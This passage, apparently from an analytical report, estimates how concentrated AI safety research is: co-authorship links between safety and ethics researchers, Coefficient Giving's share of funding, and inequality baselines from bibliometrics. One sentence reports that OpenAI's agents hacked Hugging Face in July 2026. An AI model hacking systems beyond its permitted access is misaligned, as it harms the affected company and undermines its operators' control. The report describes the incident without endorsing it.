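| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, carry 58% of the paths between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels, the same people would carry 53% of the paths between two arbitrary groups. For the top 5%, the difference is less than two percentage points. These authors connect safety to ethics mainly because they connect people throughout the network. Even in the rewired networks, where only the number of co-authors matters, the top 5% carry 77% of the paths.

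Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors to test how fragile the connections are. After they removed 100, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero, which they take as evidence of extreme fragility. But the share had to fall to zero because those 100 included all of the top 1%, and it also falls to zero in both null models.

They add that connectivity drops much faster than in the null models, but their results for the top 5% don't support this. Removing 200 authors lowered the share by 37 points in the observed network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired ties. A share of paths also doesn't measure whether the communities remain connected, since the remaining paths may go through other people. Counting the safety–ethics pairs that can still reach each other would be a better test.

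The effect of these removals on homophily is more convincing. Homophily rises from 83.1% to 89.7% without the top 200 authors and to 90.7% without the top 400. Removing the top 400, the best-connected 9% of authors, thus reduces ties between the communities from 17% of all ties to 9%. Those authors must account for a disproportionate share of direct collaboration between safety and ethics.

Distances between the communities are only slightly longer than distances within them. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% if community labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are that close, so an ethics researcher is, on average, slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between cross-community and same-community pairs is no longer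 statistically significant.

Counting ties between papers instead of people gives a different result. When a tie means that two papers share an author, 71.2% of ties join papers from the same side, but more than half of the ties involving a safety paper lead to an ethics paper. Authors may work on similar subjects even if they have separate circles of colleagues. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found that safety and ethics papers share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The study compared only subject matter and deliberately left out relations between the two communities, so it can't show whether the researchers talk to each other.

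### Who writes most of the papers?

Roytburg and Miller's data allow a rough estimate of how unevenly authorship is spread. Let k be the average number of authors per paper. The 6,442 papers then have 6,442k places for authors, and one-paper authors fill 16,126 of them. The share that goes to the 22% with two or more papers is

1 − 16,126/(6,442k) ≈ 1 − 2.5/k

If there are four authors per paper, repeat authors fill 37% of the author slots. Their share rises to half with five authors per paper and 58% with six. One-paper authors make up 78% of all authors here, but they are the majority in many fields, so this figure alone doesn't indicate unusual concentration.

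The estimate doesn't show what share of the work the top ten or top hundred authors produced, and it covers ethics as well as safety. The canon study can't provide that share either, because its creators searched for the work of prominent researchers, which made those researchers look more prolific. Anyone with the author lists from the conference survey could calculate it by ranking the authors and adding up their fractional shares.

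### Who sets the agenda?

Authors with the highest betweenness may carry ideas between groups, but they may equally be research engineers whom several teams need, or people who happened to change jobs. Neither network includes data on where a project's idea came from, so high betweenness doesn't show that an author directs the people they connect.

Citations are a closer measure of influence, and an author's position in the network may affect them. *Beyond Content* (2025) uses several centrality measures to study how authors' positions affect citations of papers at top AI conferences. As with cumulative advantage, a correlation wouldn't show whether an author's position led to the citations or good work led to both.

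To study agenda-setting, researchers would have to follow topics over time. They could take a topic such as AI control, find who proposed it, and check whether people with no ties to the originators took it up. If most later papers came from the originators' co-authors and former students, the topic would have spread through personal connections. If strangers adopted it quickly, the idea itself or the funding for it would better explain its spread.

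Even that would miss people who influence research without publishing, such as advisers who help choose mentors for MATS or grant officers who decide which proposals to fund.

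## Estimating one philanthropy's share of the funding

Many of the field's grant officers work for one organization, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures or another donor pays for them.

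The two ways to estimate the philanthropy's share of AI safety funding are to count the papers that name it in their acknowledgments and to add up its grants. Estimates range from 5% to 87%, depending on the method and the data. Most of the spread comes from the choice of denominator.

### Counting acknowledgments

The conference survey found 120 safety papers with Open Philanthropy credited in their acknowledgments, 10 with the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, and 8 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

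| Denominator | Size | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers with retrievable text | about 2,300 papers | 5% |
| Safety papers linked to a listed organization or funder | about 600 papers | at most 20% |
| Credits to the three philanthropies | 138 credits | 87% |

The 5% figure is the best estimate of how often safety papers at these conferences acknowledge the philanthropy's support. It is low mainly because most of the papers have no link to a listed organization or funder. The 20% figure excludes those papers, and it is a maximum because some of the 120 papers may not be among the 600 with a verified link.

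The 87% compares Open Philanthropy with only two other philanthropies, so papers that a government, a university or a company paid for don't affect it. It also leaves out the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. LTFF seems to rank second, so SFF can have at most 10 credits. Adding 10 credits for SFF would lower the 87% to 81%.

The number of credits a funder receives is a poor guide to how much money it gave. By one count, SFF has given about five times as much to AI safety as LTFF, but it is credited no more often. LTFF's median grant is about $25,000 and often goes to an individual, who is likely to thank the fund for it. SFF and Coefficient give larger sums to organizations, whose employees may never mention the donors who fund their salaries.

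Authors may also thank an intermediary instead of the original funder. MATS, for example, received its first grant from Open Philanthropy in 2019, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), but its fellows may thank only MATS. If the philanthropy helped pay for all 48 papers that MATS led, and none of them is among the 120, its total would be 168, or 7% of all the safety papers and 28% of the linked ones.

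Whole counting has the opposite effect, because a paper that credits Open Philanthropy for one student's scholarship counts as much as a paper whose entire team Open Philanthropy supported. The survey also reports only credits under the name Open Philanthropy. Some papers from 2026 may instead use its new name, Coefficient Giving, and a search for only the old name would miss them.

### Adding up the grants

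Grant databases record the size of each gift, but they cover mainly philanthropies. One tally, updated in January 2025, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million, or 12% of everything it gave. The tally includes only research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, so it omits work on subjects such as privacy and fairness. The median grant was $257,000 and the average was $1.67 million, so a few very large grants account for much of the total.

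For 2023, the tally gives Open Philanthropy $46 million, SFF $30 million and LTFF $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy's share of the three is 57%. The tally also has rough estimates for other sources of money, and each one lowers the share:

| Sources included for 2023 | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| The three philanthropic funds | $80 million | 57% |
| Plus AI companies' own safety teams ($32 million) | $112 million | 41% |
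| Plus academic research ($11 million) | $123 million | 37% |
| Plus corporate grant programs and small donors ($22 million) | $145 million | 32% |
| Plus the British government's AI taskforce ($125 million) | $270 million | 17% |

The figures for the other sources are much less reliable than those for the three funds. The author estimated the companies' spending by multiplying the number of safety staff at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and the smaller Conjecture by typical salaries, then doubling the result to cover other costs. His plausible range was $19 million to $54 million. He thought the estimate was probably too low because companies like OpenAI spend so much on computing power.

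The academic figure depends on what counts as safety. It consists of $10 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the author's guess of $1 million for everything else, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million. At the upper end, the share in the third row would be 25% instead of 37%. A definition as broad as ETO's, which includes explainability and bias, would count far more publicly funded university research.

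The last two rows combine grants that some funders made in 2023 with money that others had only announced. OpenAI announced its $10 million grant program in December, so hardly any of that money can have reached researchers that year. The British government announced £100 million for its taskforce in April. The rows therefore probably understate Open Philanthropy's share of what researchers received in 2023.

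### Two totals for the same funder

A dataset on the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026 lists 79 grants and public programs worth $763.6 million. Open Philanthropy accounts for $176.8 million of this, or 23%. But the philanthropy's annual totals for AI safety giving in the same dataset add up to $304.5 million, even though they run only to 2024.

The two figures differ because the itemized list includes only the grants that the compiler recorded individually. The compiler rightly warns against adding the two figures together. Dividing $304.5 million by the total of $763.6 million, which gives 40%, would also be wrong, because that total includes only $176.8 million of the philanthropy's money. The total must also use the larger figure, which raises it to $891.4 million and gives a share of 34%.

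| What the total includes | Share using itemized grants | Share using annual totals |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the dataset | 23% | 34% |
| Everything plus $160 million for AI companies' own teams | 19% | 29% |
| Without the 2017 grant to OpenAI | 20% | 32% |
| Without government programs | 42% | 55% |
| Without the OpenAI grant or government programs | 37% | 53% |

The second row adds five years of company spending, using the 2023 estimate of $32 million for each year. The result is only illustrative, because the companies' teams were smaller before 2023 and have grown since.

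The OpenAI grant gave the company's nonprofit $30 million in 2017. Forbes India's *Change agents* describes the money as coming from Moskovitz and Tuna through their foundation. The grant made up more than two thirds of the AI safety total for that year. OpenAI presented itself as focused on safety at the time, but the grant was for general support, so some of it probably paid for making AI more capable. Excluding the grant lowers the philanthropy's share by only two to five percentage points, whereas excluding government funding raises the share by about 20 points.

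The dataset is uneven for other funders too. It has $18.7 million in named AI safety grants from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. The estimate in the tally of grant databases is $32 million. For SFF, the dataset's figure seems too high. It has $42.3 million for 2023, while the tally includes only about $30 million in AI safety grants for that year.

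### Have governments overtaken philanthropy?

The dataset's compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The itemized figures support this for recent years. About $577 million of the total dates from 2022 or later, including practically all of the governments' $339 million, which leaves roughly $230 million for philanthropies. Over the whole period, philanthropies are still ahead, with $415 million.

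Coefficient Giving's own figures contradict the claim for 2024 and 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organizations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The total, $519 million, is one and a half times the dataset's figure for all governments in all years. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed another $352 million.

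The dataset misses most of Coefficient's grants because the compiler couldn't record every grant. It has 79 entries for all funders over two decades, whereas Coefficient made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025 alone.

The dataset also counts the full multi-year budgets of government programs, such as Canada's 50 million Canadian dollars over five years and Australia's 29.9 million Australian dollars over four. It may not fully include the UK AI Security Institute's current budget of about £50 million a year, but adding two more years of that budget, about $125 million, would bring the governments' total to only $464 million.

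The claim is better supported for 2023. Britain's £100 million exceeded the grants of the three philanthropic funds in the tally, though it was the amount announced, not a year's spending. Government funding is also larger if philanthropy means only Coefficient's grants for technical safety, which were $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. But the dataset classes much of the government money as fieldbuilding, so the broader philanthropic figure is the fairer comparison.

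### The share in 2025 and 2026

For more recent years, the best source is a directory of AI safety funders on the website of Manifund, a platform for public grantmaking. The directory's figures are often best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
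| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

Coefficient's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. The HHI falls from 0.54 to 0.33, which is equivalent to going from about two equal funders to three. Another version of the directory, apparently an earlier one, lists $400 million for Coefficient in 2025 and $350 million for Longview in 2026. Those figures give Coefficient almost the same shares, 72% and 56%.

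According to the notes to that earlier version, the compiler got the $400 million by adding up the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. The total leaves out any unpublished grants but may include some that aren't about AI. If Coefficient's own figure of $351 million replaces the directory's, the share for 2025 is 69%.

The definition matters more for 2024. Coefficient gave $168 million that year including security and fieldbuilding, or $46 million for technical safety alone. The historical dataset has only about $28 million for technical safety, so a comparison of 2024 with 2025 has to use figures that cover the same programs. Coefficient's giving more than doubled between those years by the broader definition and more than tripled by the narrower one.

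#### How solid is the fall to 54%?

Coefficient's $1 billion figure for 2026 is fairly reliable, since the organization says it is on track to exceed it. But money committed in 2026 isn't necessarily paid out that year. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and its staff recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. These grants total about $300 million, and the recipients will spend much of it after 2026.

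The forecasts for several other funders are weaker. For Longview, the earlier version of the directory doubled the growth in its reported total during the first half of 2026, from $89 million to $266 million. The lower figure of $200 million assumes that giving will slow down. Macroscopic's $100 million seems to be its whole planned budget, including money for animal welfare and other causes.

The OpenAI Foundation's spending is the biggest uncertainty. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), but that total also covers health, jobs and community programs. The $250 million in the directory is a guess based on the $130 million in grants the foundation had announced. The foundation's "A.I. resilience" program also includes biological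 threats and the safety of young users. In 2024, the foundation gave only about $7.6 million for all purposes, including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley.

Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's expected share in 2026 is 62%. The share is likely to fall from its 2025 level, but perhaps not as far as 54%.

#### Who is missing from the directory?

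The directory may also leave out a good deal of philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that donors gave between $9 billion and $15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, about 20 times as much as they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies between $450 million and $750 million for AI safety and security. Coefficient's $168 million would be only 22% to 37% of that total.

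This is hard to reconcile with the directory, because it would mean that other donors gave at least $280 million in 2024, whereas those in the directory gave $157 million in 2025. Part of the gap could be Coefficient's own grants for AI policy, which the $168 million doesn't seem to include. Coefficient may also count donors who don't specialize in AI safety. The 72% therefore covers only the specialist funders that the directory's compiler knew about, and Coefficient's share of all philanthropic money is probably lower.

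Adding government funding lowers the 2025 share from 72% to 64%. The amount added is about $75 million, the sum of the UK institute's annual budget, a fifth of Canada's program and a quarter of Australia's. It omits other public programs, such as those of the British research agency ARIA and the NSF, because there is no figure for what they spent that year.

Frontier labs' spending on their own safety teams could matter much more. The headcount dataset lists 85 safety staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They would cost about $45 million a year at the rates used in the 2023 tally ($400,000 per employee at DeepMind and $600,000 at the other two). But the labs may have three times as many safety staff, and Coefficient Giving notes that people working on safety at the big companies could earn millions of dollars a year. Three times the staff at $2 million each would cost $510 million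 a year.

| Sources included for 2025 | Total | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funders in the directory | $566 million | 72% |
| Plus governments | $641 million | 64% |
| Plus governments and labs (low estimate) | $686 million | 60% |
| Plus governments and labs (high estimate) | $1,151 million | 36% |

Even the high estimate omits most of the computing power that the labs use for safety research. If they spend heavily on that computing power, the three labs together may well fund more safety research than Coefficient does. None of these sources includes any lab's safety budget, so their spending is the largest gap in every estimate of Coefficient's share.

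### Regranted money

Some money appears in two funders' totals because one gave it to the other, which then passed it on. Suppose that funder A gives a in total, including an amount r to funder B, and that B regrants all of r. If T is the sum of both funders' reported giving and everyone else's, then r is in T twice. A's share can be either

a / (T − r)

if the original source gets the credit, or

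(a − r) / (T − r)

if the credit goes to whoever chose the final recipient. The first formula is better for measuring how much the field depends on A's money, and the second for measuring how many decisions A makes.

The difference is small for the funders in these estimates. LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, about $2 million of it for AI safety if the money followed LTFF's usual mix. The chart in the 2023 tally leaves gifts to LTFF out of Open Philanthropy's total. If the $46 million figure also excludes them, crediting the $2 million to Open Philanthropy raises its share from 57% to 60%. Open Philanthropy also supplied $5 million of the NSF's $20 million program, so even government funding isn't entirely separate from its own.

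Two newer funders could matter slightly more in 2026. Lightcone Commons, which expects to give $45 million, has initial funding from Moskovitz, Tallinn, LTFF and others. BlueDot Impact, a training organization and Coefficient grantee, expects to make $11 million in grants of its own. Even if Moskovitz and Coefficient supplied all of this money, their share in 2026 would rise from 54% to at most 57%.

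Regranting has a larger effect on the number of independent decisions. A young researcher might apply to LTFF, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot and be assessed by three different sets of judges, though some of the money comes from the same donors. The judges can disagree with Coefficient about who deserves a grant, but the three programs could all lose funding if their common donors change their minds about AI safety.

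### Money given and money advised

Most of the money Coefficient directs belongs to its donors. In 2025, it directed over $1 billion across all causes, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The letter doesn't break down these other donors' money by cause. If they paid for a fifth of the AI safety grants, as they did across all causes, then Good Ventures gave about $327 million, or 58% of the directory's total. Its share would be 72% if the other donors gave nothing to AI safety, and 37% if all $200 million of their money went to AI safety.

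In late 2024, one critic publicly estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, excluding gifts that other donors would have made anyway. A staff member replied that this was wrong, particularly for AI governance. The later letter implies that other donors provided roughly 15% of the money in 2024. The critic's estimate can be right only if those donors would have given about 70% of that money without any advice.

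Coefficient also influences money that isn't counted in its own total. It advises more than 20 donors who give significant amounts to AI safety, though they turn down many of its suggestions. A donor may follow its advice on one grant but not the next, so the totals don't show how much of the field's money reflects Coefficient's judgment.

### Does one funder shape the field's ideas?

Critics of concentrated funding argue that it affects what researchers think as well as what they can afford. Someone who needs a salary will tend to propose work that the main funder likes. Those who get funded then train newcomers and advise other donors. The funder's assumptions can spread this way until they look like conclusions that many people reached independently, even if the funder never told anyone what to study.

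*two coefficient givings beat one twice as big* compares a dominant funder to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. If one funder misjudges a researcher, the researcher can apply to another if there is one of similar size. The essay acknowledges that AI safety has several funders besides Coefficient. This weakens the comparison for small projects, which several of them could support. The comparison still fits an organization that needs $50 million fairly well, because no other funder in the directory gave much more than that in all of 2025.

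Coefficient Giving accepts part of the criticism. It writes that it and Good Ventures make up a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding in the field, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. It names Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) as independent sources of funding and advice. It also claims that outside donors can find grants two to five times as cost-effective as the least effective ones Good Ventures makes. That claim comes from an appeal to donors, but if it is right, the field's dependence on one source leaves very good projects unfunded.

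Coefficient admits it was slow to see that more capable AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and this mistake is the best evidence of its influence. After it changed its mind, it increased its technical grants by $111 million in a year. AISTOF was already funding such work, but it had raised only about $30 million in three years, so it could not have filled the gap. One organization's judgment therefore delayed a lot of research, although some projects might not have been ready earlier.

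#### The dispute over conservative groups

Political work is a more contested example. Good Ventures doesn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center groups that work on AI policy. Coefficient's staff say that they recommend such groups to other donors, and that the shortage is of promising projects, not money. They estimate that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, are available.

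Critics respond that the shortage of projects may result from Good Ventures' preferences, because people don't start organizations that they expect the largest donor to reject. Both sides could be right about the facts. Money can be available for a kind of work that few people prepared to do because they had long assumed it wouldn't be funded.

Good Ventures has stopped funding several kinds of work that it used to support, and what happened to that work could help settle how much its preferences affect the field. If other donors took over most of the projects, the effect is limited. If the work shrank and few people proposed anything similar afterwards, the critics have a strong case. Some projects end for other reasons, so a study would have to compare this work with similar work that Good Ventures continued to fund.

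#### Disagreement among grantees

Coefficient's main defense is that its grantees disagree with it and with one another. Its staff say they have funded hundreds of people who reject major premises of their work, including some who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. This is good evidence that Coefficient doesn't strictly require grantees to share its views. It is weaker evidence that grantees feel free to criticize the donors themselves. One critic believed that doing so would make a grant from Good Ventures less likely.

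Many of Good Ventures' leading grantees want less than half of their budget to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can bring in about a dollar more from Good Ventures. The limit protects grantees from losing all their funding if Good Ventures leaves. But new donors can enlarge an organization without making it much less dependent on Good Ventures, because its contribution grows along with theirs.

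Coefficient has also changed who makes its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Spreading decisions among many grantmakers should make the choices more varied than a central committee's, but it also leaves fewer people to catch a bad grant.

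Coefficient Giving is trying to create organizations that it thinks should exist, which gives it more influence over the research agenda than choosing among applications does. It warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who carry out the funder's plan. It is more likely to avoid this if more of the new organizations' ideas come from their founders.

#### How far the influence reaches

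If only about 5% of safety papers at the big conferences credit the philanthropy in their acknowledgments, most of their authors probably didn't need its approval, even allowing for indirect support. This limits what critics can claim about its influence, which is likely to be strongest among nonprofits, fellowship programs and independent researchers, because they have fewer other sources of support than university professors or lab employees.

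Coefficient's influence can extend beyond the organizations it funds, as people and ideas move between organizations. According to MATS, over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety, and they make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, pioneered work on AI control, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute now also pursue. Early funding may have helped the idea spread, or Coefficient may only have recognized a good idea that others would have adopted anyway.

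Redwood also shows why the independence of grantees matters outside research. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient helped Redwood get started and still funds it. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. This work was independent of OpenAI, but Redwood depends heavily on a philanthropy whose main donors have had ties to one of OpenAI's competitors.

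Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India puts the couple's stake at an estimated $500 million. In early 2025 they moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any significant return would go to philanthropy, and to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. They no longer stand to profit personally, but their philanthropy would have more to give if Anthropic became more valuable, so a weaker conflict remains. Neither they nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

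Coefficient expects a large amount of new philanthropic money and is hiring people to work with more donors. If those donors choose their own grants, Coefficient's influence will shrink along with its share of the giving. If they mostly follow its advice, Coefficient will steer more money than before, even as Good Ventures' share falls.

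## How unequal authorship, citation and funding are in science generally

A minority of researchers account for a disproportionate share of papers, citations and grants in science generally, so a skewed distribution in AI safety isn't unusual in itself. We need to know how much inequality is normal to judge whether AI safety is more concentrated than other fields.

### Lotka's law

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had written. His chemists were the 6,891 people whose names begin with A or B in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916. His 1,325 physicists came from a history of outstanding work in physics up to 1900. He found that authors with n papers are about 1/n² as numerous as authors with one:

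Authors with n papers ≈ (authors with one paper) / n²

Under Lotka's inverse-square law, for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two and 11 have three. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, or about 1.645, so authors with one paper make up 1/1.645, or 61%, of the total. About 15% write two papers, 7% write three and 6% write more than ten. In Lotka's data, 57.9% of the chemists had one paper.

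*Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) states the law's fractions as shares of the authors with one paper, not of all authors. It's easy to mix these up. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) applies the fractions to all authors in an example where 1,000 authors include 600 with one paper, 250 with two, 111 with three and 63 with four. Those four groups alone add up to 1,024. The correct numbers are about 608, 152, 68 and 38.

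Bensman and Smolinsky's main criticism is that Lotka ignored the most productive authors when he fitted his curve. For the chemists, he fitted it only up to 30 papers per author, although Emil Abderhalden had 346. The chemists he left out wrote 17% of the chemists' papers. Lotka's law is therefore a better guide to the many authors who publish little than to the few who publish the most.

The exponent also varies by field. If it is *a* instead of 2, the share of authors with one paper is

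1 / (1 + 1/2ᵃ + 1/3ᵃ + …)

In Lotka's law, a higher exponent means that a larger share of authors have only one paper. *Lotka's Law and Authorship Distribution in Coronary Artery Disease Research* (2021) found an exponent of 2.54 for South African research on heart disease, which implies that 75% of authors have only one paper.

*Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) concludes that authors in AI as a whole follow the inverse-square law, but its own test contradicts this. The largest gap between the data and the law was 0.20 with an exponent of 2, above the 0.0185 limit for an acceptable fit, and only 0.007 with an exponent of 2.84. The higher exponent implies that about 81% of AI authors wrote just one paper.

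### Why 78% isn't alarming

In Roytburg and Miller's corpus of safety and ethics papers, 78% of authors have only one paper. That is well above Lotka's 61% but slightly below the estimate for AI as a whole.

Part of the difference from Lotka comes from how few of each author's papers the corpus can contain. It covers twelve conferences over six years, so a researcher with a long career may appear in it only once. Suppose a field follows Lotka's law exactly, and a corpus captures a random fraction of its papers. Some authors disappear completely, and many of the others are left with a single paper:

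| Fraction of papers captured | Visible authors with one paper |
|---|---|
| All | 61% |
| Half | 65% |
| A fifth | 71% |
| A tenth | 74% |

A long period doesn't help if the corpus is narrow in other ways. *A Single Journal Study* (2013) covered a Malaysian computer science journal from 1985 to 2007, and 333 of the journal's 424 authors (78.5%) had written for it only once. Many of them had presumably published elsewhere.

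Large teams also raise the share of authors with only one paper. Lotka credited only the senior author of a joint paper, whereas Roytburg and Miller count everyone. If a professor publishes five papers, each with three students who never publish again, Lotka would count one author with five papers. Roytburg and Miller would count 16 authors, 15 of whom (94%) have one paper.

The third cause is the rapid entry of new authors, who haven't had time to write a second paper. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, compared with 121% for AI as a whole. In the conference survey, 84% of the safety papers from 2020 to 2025 appeared in 2024 and 2025. Many of their authors will publish again, but a corpus that ends in 2025 can't include those later papers.

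None of this suggests that a few authors dominate the field. If its authors follow a version of Lotka's law, a 78% share with only one paper implies an exponent of about 2.7. Fewer than 1% would then have more than ten papers, compared with 6% under the original law. The corpus could still include a few extremely productive people.

The share of papers that the most productive researchers write is a more direct measure. *The European research elite* (2025) reports that the top 10% of academics surveyed in 11 countries wrote 45.9% of the journal articles, and the top 5% wrote 33%. The survey had 17,211 respondents and first appeared in 2016, according to *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024). It ranked researchers within their own country and group of disciplines, so differences in publishing habits between fields such as medicine and history had little effect on who counted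 as the top 10%. No one has published the same figure for AI safety.

### The top 1% of scientists by citations

Citations are distributed more unequally among scientists than papers are. The largest study of the trend in citation inequality, *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021), covers about 4 million authors and 26 million papers in the natural, medical and agricultural sciences. Between 2000 and 2015, the share of citations that went to the most-cited 1% of scientists rose from 14% to 21%, and the Gini coefficient for citations rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

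Nielsen and Andersen adjusted for the growing number of citations in the literature and checked for several other distortions. They compared full credit for every author with fractional credit, and reported physics separately. They also repeated the analysis with random samples that matched the number of authors in 2000, and with a fixed set of journals, because a growing database could otherwise create a trend.

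Citation concentration fell in only one of the 13 broad fields in the study's table, computer science, where it dropped by 7%. This is weak evidence about AI, because the table covers only about 15,000 computer science papers, compared with 9.6 million in clinical medicine. The study used journal articles, but much computer science research is published at conferences.

The study didn't test why inequality rose. The University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'* mentions three possible causes: large projects in which many people have secondary roles, short academic careers, and funding that increasingly goes to researchers who are already highly cited. The funding pattern would be a form of cumulative advantage. Large projects and short careers add many people with few citations, which could raise the top 1%'s share even if the leading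 scientists had no more influence than before.

*Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) finds similar inequality inside universities. In its Google Scholar data, the most-cited 10% of scientists at leading universities such as Princeton and Cambridge receive about 65% of the citations, and the less-cited half receive 3%.

### Papers, citations and grants in Quebec

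Few studies measure papers, citations and funding for the same people. *Which scientific elites?* (Larivière, Macaluso and colleagues, 2010) does so for all 13,479 university professors and researchers in Quebec. The conference version, *Which Scientific Elite?* (2009), gives the details. The names came from official lists, so the study includes people who published nothing. It covers articles and citations from 2000 to 2007 and 6.8 billion Canadian dollars in funding from 1999 to 2006. The team checked by hand which articles belonged to people on the lists rather than to others with the same name, and discarded half of the initial 125,656 articles.

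| What is counted | Share of all researchers who have 80% of it | Share of those who published |
|---|---|---|
| Funded projects | 27% | no figure |
| Papers | 20% | 42% |
| Funding | 14% | no figure |
| Citations | 10% | 19% |

A tenth of Quebec's researchers had 80% of the citations, which looks more unequal than Frahm and Shepelyansky's 65%. But almost a third of the Quebec researchers had no article in the database, often because they wrote books or published in French. Without them, 19% of the researchers had 80% of the citations, which is much closer to Frahm and Shepelyansky's newer result. In education, excluding people without articles raises the share of researchers who wrote 80% of the papers from 9% to 54%.

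The top researchers also differed from one measure to another. Only 3.2% of researchers were in the top 10% for all four of papers, citations, projects and funding, while about 20% were in the top 10% for at least one. Both figures would be 10% if the same people led on every measure, and they would be 0.01% and 34% if the four rankings were unrelated. The top groups therefore overlapped far more than they would by chance, but half of the best-funded researchers were among neither the most productive nor the most cited.

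Money was more concentrated than papers partly because a grant may be recorded under one principal investigator but shared with a whole team. This problem is larger in AI safety, where many grants go to organizations and a list of recipients doesn't show how many researchers each grant supports.

Funding inequality seems to have risen elsewhere since 1985, according to evidence cited in *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (2026), a study of Canada's science and engineering research council. The study also cites evidence that researchers who have had grants are more likely to get new ones, which fits cumulative advantage but doesn't prove it.

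*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) found that extra money for the best-funded researchers generally brought diminishing gains in papers and impact. This supports spreading grants more widely among established academics. It is less relevant to a new AI safety organization, which may need a large grant before it can start work.

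These studies measure inequality among recipients of funding, so they can't serve as a baseline for Coefficient Giving's share, which measures concentration among funders. A single funder could divide its money equally among a thousand researchers, or a hundred funders could all support the same laboratory. Comparing Coefficient's share with other fields would require the largest funder's share in each field, with government money counted in all fields, including AI safety, or in none.

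### Company papers in AI at large

AI as a whole is the nearest comparison for AI safety, since the two fields share conferences, companies and many researchers. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, compared AI papers by universities and companies from 2012 to 2021. They used the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of over 260 million publications, and kept only papers in journals and conference proceedings. Multiplying their numbers of papers by the average citations gives approximate totals:

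| Papers written by | Papers | Citations per paper | Total citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 72,000 | 17 | 1,240,000 | 76% |
| Universities and companies together | 3,800 | 70 | 266,000 | 16% |
| Companies only | 1,500 | 84 | 125,000 | 8% |

Papers that companies wrote by themselves received only 8% of all the citations in the table. Google, Microsoft and Facebook received almost 80% of those citations, or about 6% of the total. They also took part in some of the joint papers, and if they took part in all of them, their share would be at most 22%.

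A frontier lab's share of all safety citations should be compared with the 6% to 22% range, not the 80%. Even that comparison is rough, because Färber and Tampakis excluded papers written only by nonprofits or government institutes, and about a quarter of the AI papers had no listed affiliation.

In the generative AI data from Strauss and colleagues, the share of citations depends just as much on which organizations are counted. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have 83% of the five companies' citations, close to the figure for AI at large, but 50% of the total when the six universities are included.

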